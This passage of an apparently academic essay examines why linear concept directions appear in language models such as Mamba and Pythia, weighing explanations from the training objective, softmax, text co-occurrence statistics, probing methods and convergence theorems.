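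Comparing these two models doesn't show whether a residual stream makes directions cleaner or more common. Training a transformer and a Mamba, each with and without residual connections, would test this, though deep networks are hard to train without them.

### Other losses and other objectives

Parallel directions can also arise without softmax. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the training of a linear network under squared error. Their data have two binary concepts, shape and colour, and they track the cosine between the square–circle difference for red objects and the same difference for blue ones. Under their symmetry assumptions, this cosine ends at

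c = (1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out))

ν_in describes the inputs and ν_out describes the training targets. Each is 0 if the two shape differences are parallel there and 1 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the differences are at right angles in the inputs (ν_in = 1) and have a cosine of 0.92 in the targets (ν_out = 0.04). Training then brings the differences in the hidden layer to a cosine of 0.67. The targets have more influence in a deeper network, and with five hidden layers the cosine in the last one reaches 0.87. Unlike the log-odds theorems, this result covers hidden layers. Small image classifiers followed the same trend with depth.

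This theory also depends on the training targets, so it partly attributes linearity to the training objective, though not to next-token prediction in particular. Yang and colleagues note that next-token targets are noisier than a classifier's hand-made labels, which should make directions less parallel unless the inputs already have a clear structure.

Yang and colleagues proved that two common kinds of non-linear function make difference vectors less parallel, under assumptions that include very wide layers. In the transformer Gemma 4 E2B, they removed the non-linear function from the feed-forward block just before the final residual stream. The difference vectors became more parallel for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested, such as English–Spanish. Probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point. A gap in parallelism between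 two architectures could therefore come from their non-linear functions rather than from recurrence.

The most direct way to test whether the training objective causes linearity is to change the objective and keep everything else the same. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) describes three GPT-style models with the same architecture and training text but different objectives, including next-token prediction and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The study compares the models with human brain activity and does not test for concept directions. Repeating the design with probes and steering vectors, for both a transformer and Mamba, would provide evidence about the objective's role that replications across architectures can't.

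Linear directions don't depend on predicting the next token in particular, since researchers routinely use linear probes to read grammatical properties from masked language models such as BERT, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides. But these models are a weak test of why the directions arise, because they also score words with a softmax. The log-odds derivation applies to them unchanged, with f(x) taken at the masked position. Jiang and colleagues' simulation also used masking. Diffusion language models that generate text by filling in masked tokens have much the same loss, so they would not separate the explanations either.

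Yang and colleagues tested DINOv3, a vision transformer that learned from images without predicting text, and found that its representations of differences in shape became more parallel in deeper layers. This is further evidence that next-token prediction isn't necessary for linearity, although DINOv3's training loss still compares softmax probabilities.

The training objective does affect the result in other comparisons. Mikolov and colleagues compared two older sets of word vectors trained on the same 37 million words. One model was trained to predict the next word, and the other to score real text above text with a word replaced. With 100-dimensional vectors, the next-word model solved 18.7% of the grammatical analogies and the scoring model solved 5.0%, but the two did about equally well on a test of semantic relations. The networks also differed in structure, so the gap on analogies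 can't be attributed to the objective alone.

The bracket experiments in *Refit the Probe* also showed that the training target influences which concepts are readable in a model. This does not imply that the target makes those concepts linear.

### The statistics of text

Mamba and Pythia were also trained on the same text. If the text has a regular structure, any method that compresses it into vectors might produce concept directions.

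Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derived directions from word counts, with no neural network. They start from pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would produce. They assume that each word has binary attributes and that each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby. With two attributes a and b, each equal to 1 or −1 and equally common at both values, the PMI of words i and j is, up to a constant,

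PMI(i, j) = γ_1 a_i a_j + γ_2 b_i b_j

where γ_1 and γ_2 measure how strongly each attribute affects co-occurrence. The vectors (√γ_1 a_i, √γ_2 b_i) have exactly these dot products. If a is royalty and b is gender, the difference between "king" and "queen" is (0, 2√γ_2), and so is the difference between "man" and "woman".

Gradient descent isn't necessary for parallel word differences, because they also appear in word vectors made by factorising a table of co-occurrence counts. Korchinski and colleagues obtained working analogies this way from Wikipedia counts. Their theory explains why analogies survive even after removing every co-occurrence of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen", from the data. Gender affects how often each word appears with thousands of others, so the rest of the table still contains the pattern.

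Co-occurrence may also explain how models arrange categories. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observed that words close together in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, appear together more often. From this they predicted that one leading axis of variation would separate plants from animals, and that later axes would separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in simple word vectors and in the unembedding of the transformer Gemma 2B. The prediction does not depend on attention, so it should hold equally for Mamba's unembedding. Testing this would require only the weights and a list of words.

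Both theories describe vectors for single words, not activations for sentences. They do without gradient descent and layers but still have a linear readout, because a factorised table uses dot products to predict its entries, much as a language model's unembedding uses them to predict tokens.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a 2025 study in which linear maps from a subject to a fact tended to emerge when the words involved often appeared together in the training data, but not when they rarely did. Sharma and colleagues found that such maps worked for a minority of relations in both Mamba and Pythia. If the same relations succeed in both models, and their frequency in the corpus predicts which ones, the training text explains the agreement better than the training objective alone does.

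The text alone isn't sufficient, however. Mikolov and colleagues compared their recurrent network with latent semantic analysis, an older method that factorises word counts, on the same news text. With 640 numbers per word, the network's vectors solved 34.7% of the grammatical analogies, while the older method's vectors solved 11.3%. Korchinski and colleagues found that factorising the logarithm of the counts gave better analogies than factorising the counts themselves, which suggests one reason such methods can differ.

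In the log-odds theorem, the text and the objective together explain linearity. The theorem's main assumption is a regularity in text, that a concept shifts the log-odds equally across word pairs and contexts, and softmax turns this regularity into parallel vectors. The gradient-descent theorem makes a stronger claim, that the vectors align even without the regularity. Training one architecture on two artificial corpora, one with constant log-odds for each concept and one where they vary irregularly, would distinguish the two mechanisms. If the directions disappear when the model is trained on the irregular corpus, they came from the regularity in the text.

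### Tools and untrained networks

Autoencoders can't support the second premise, that the models share linear directions, because they impose that form themselves. A successful probe is better evidence, but the result can depend on what researchers choose to probe for. In one case described in the survey, a transformer trained on a board game seemed to represent the pieces non-linearly until researchers changed the labels to "my stone" and "your stone". A linear probe then reached 99% accuracy in the fourth of seven layers.

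Researchers learned something about the model from the new labels, but searching over labels also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If researchers find no linear representation of a concept in Mamba using the labels that worked in Pythia, and then find other labels that work, the two models share linearity only in a loose sense. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the labels before they test the second architecture.

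A probe can detect which words are present even in an untrained network, but random weights don't make the differences between paired words parallel. With independent random vectors of 768 numbers, the cosine between king − queen and man − woman would typically be within about 0.04 of zero. Parallel differences across unrelated words are therefore evidence of training, while a high probe score may not be. Pairs that all swap the same two words are an exception, because their differences are identical at the embedding even before training.

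### What equal predictions guarantee

Another possibility is that any two good language models must have similar representations, whatever their architecture. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of this for the final layer. Suppose two models share a vocabulary and give every next token exactly the same probability in every context. Then an invertible linear map relates the parts of their final activations that affect the probabilities, and another relates the corresponding parts of their unembeddings. Such maps keep parallel vectors parallel, so within those parts, a linear property holds in all models with the same predictions or in none.

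If Mamba and Pythia made identical predictions, that alone would imply their agreement at the last layer, so the agreement would not be separate evidence about the cause of linearity. The theorem can't explain why linearity holds in all such models rather than none. Real models also differ in their predictions, and the theorem doesn't cover models whose predictions are only nearly identical.

Models that make the same predictions can differ without limit in components that don't affect the probabilities. In the example where every activation was a multiple of (1, 1), changing a difference vector along (1, −1) doesn't change the predictions. Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers nevertheless see parallel differences in the full vectors, which equal predictions don't guarantee. The activations and unembeddings may happen to span the whole space, which would leave no components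 that don't affect the probabilities. They suggest that otherwise the training algorithm or the architecture must favour some of the many equivalent models over others. This counts against explaining linearity by the objective alone.

The theorem also does not determine the angles between concepts. A linear map can send (1, 0) to (1, 1) and keep (0, 1) where it is, which turns a right angle into 45 degrees without changing any prediction, provided the unembedding changes to match. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same. In a replication, that choice determines what counts as agreement. Equal predictions do not require two architectures to have the same angles between concepts, so if the angles do match, the match needs a further explanation.

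### Do models converge on shared representations?

Convergence hypotheses also cover layers before the last. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that models with the same tokenizer and training data draw on one universal set of features, so that a linear map plus an offset can convert one model's activations into another's. They fitted such a map from Gemma-2B to Gemma-9B and used it to transfer steering vectors. A vector that made the smaller model write about dogs had the same effect on the larger one after mapping.

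Both models are transformers from one family, so the result is not evidence of convergence across architectures. The nearest equivalent across architectures is Bosco and Srinivasan's rotation of a harm probe from Llama to Falcon-Mamba, which worked only when they fitted the rotation on the right kind of prompts. A much better test would be to move a set of steering vectors between Pythia and Mamba using a map fitted on unrelated text. The two models share a tokenizer and a training corpus, as the hypothesis requires.

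The broader Platonic representation hypothesis holds that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even across text and images, because they all model the same world. When Gröger and colleagues corrected the similarity for chance, the part that remained was agreement about nearest neighbours. Models can agree in this way even if they encode concepts non-linearly. For example, two models can place the same words close together without either having a direction for gender.

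Even if Mamba and Pythia learn the same features, that would not identify the cause, which could be the training objective, the text or both. Some evidence also goes against full convergence. The GRUs that learned to repeat sequences used separate subspaces or an onion code depending on their size, so the same objective can produce either linear or non-linear codes.

### What to expect of later architectures

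How confidently we can expect linearity in a new architecture depends on what it changes. If it replaces only the sequence mixer, parallel differences between related words should still appear in the unembedding, because the derivation doesn't involve the mixer and word-vector analogies predate attention-based language models. It would be surprising if a new recurrent design trained on ordinary text lacked these parallel differences.

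There is less reason to expect linear directions in middle layers, or for concepts such as truthfulness or harm that no pair of tokens expresses. The theorems don't cover these cases, so the evidence comes from successful probes and steering in the models tested so far, including Falcon-Mamba. A new architecture needs its own tests before anyone uses a truthfulness probe on it for safety.

A small recurrent memory is another reason for caution, because nothing about next-token prediction rules out an onion code.

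Changes to the objective deserve as much attention as changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning after pretraining rewards whole answers and doesn't train the model to match the log-odds of text. Neither of Jiang and colleagues' theorems covers a concept learned mainly at that stage, such as what a grader wants, even in an ordinary transformer. Comparing the same probes before and after this training, in a transformer and a hybrid, would show whether changing the objective disturbs concept directions more than changing the mixer does.
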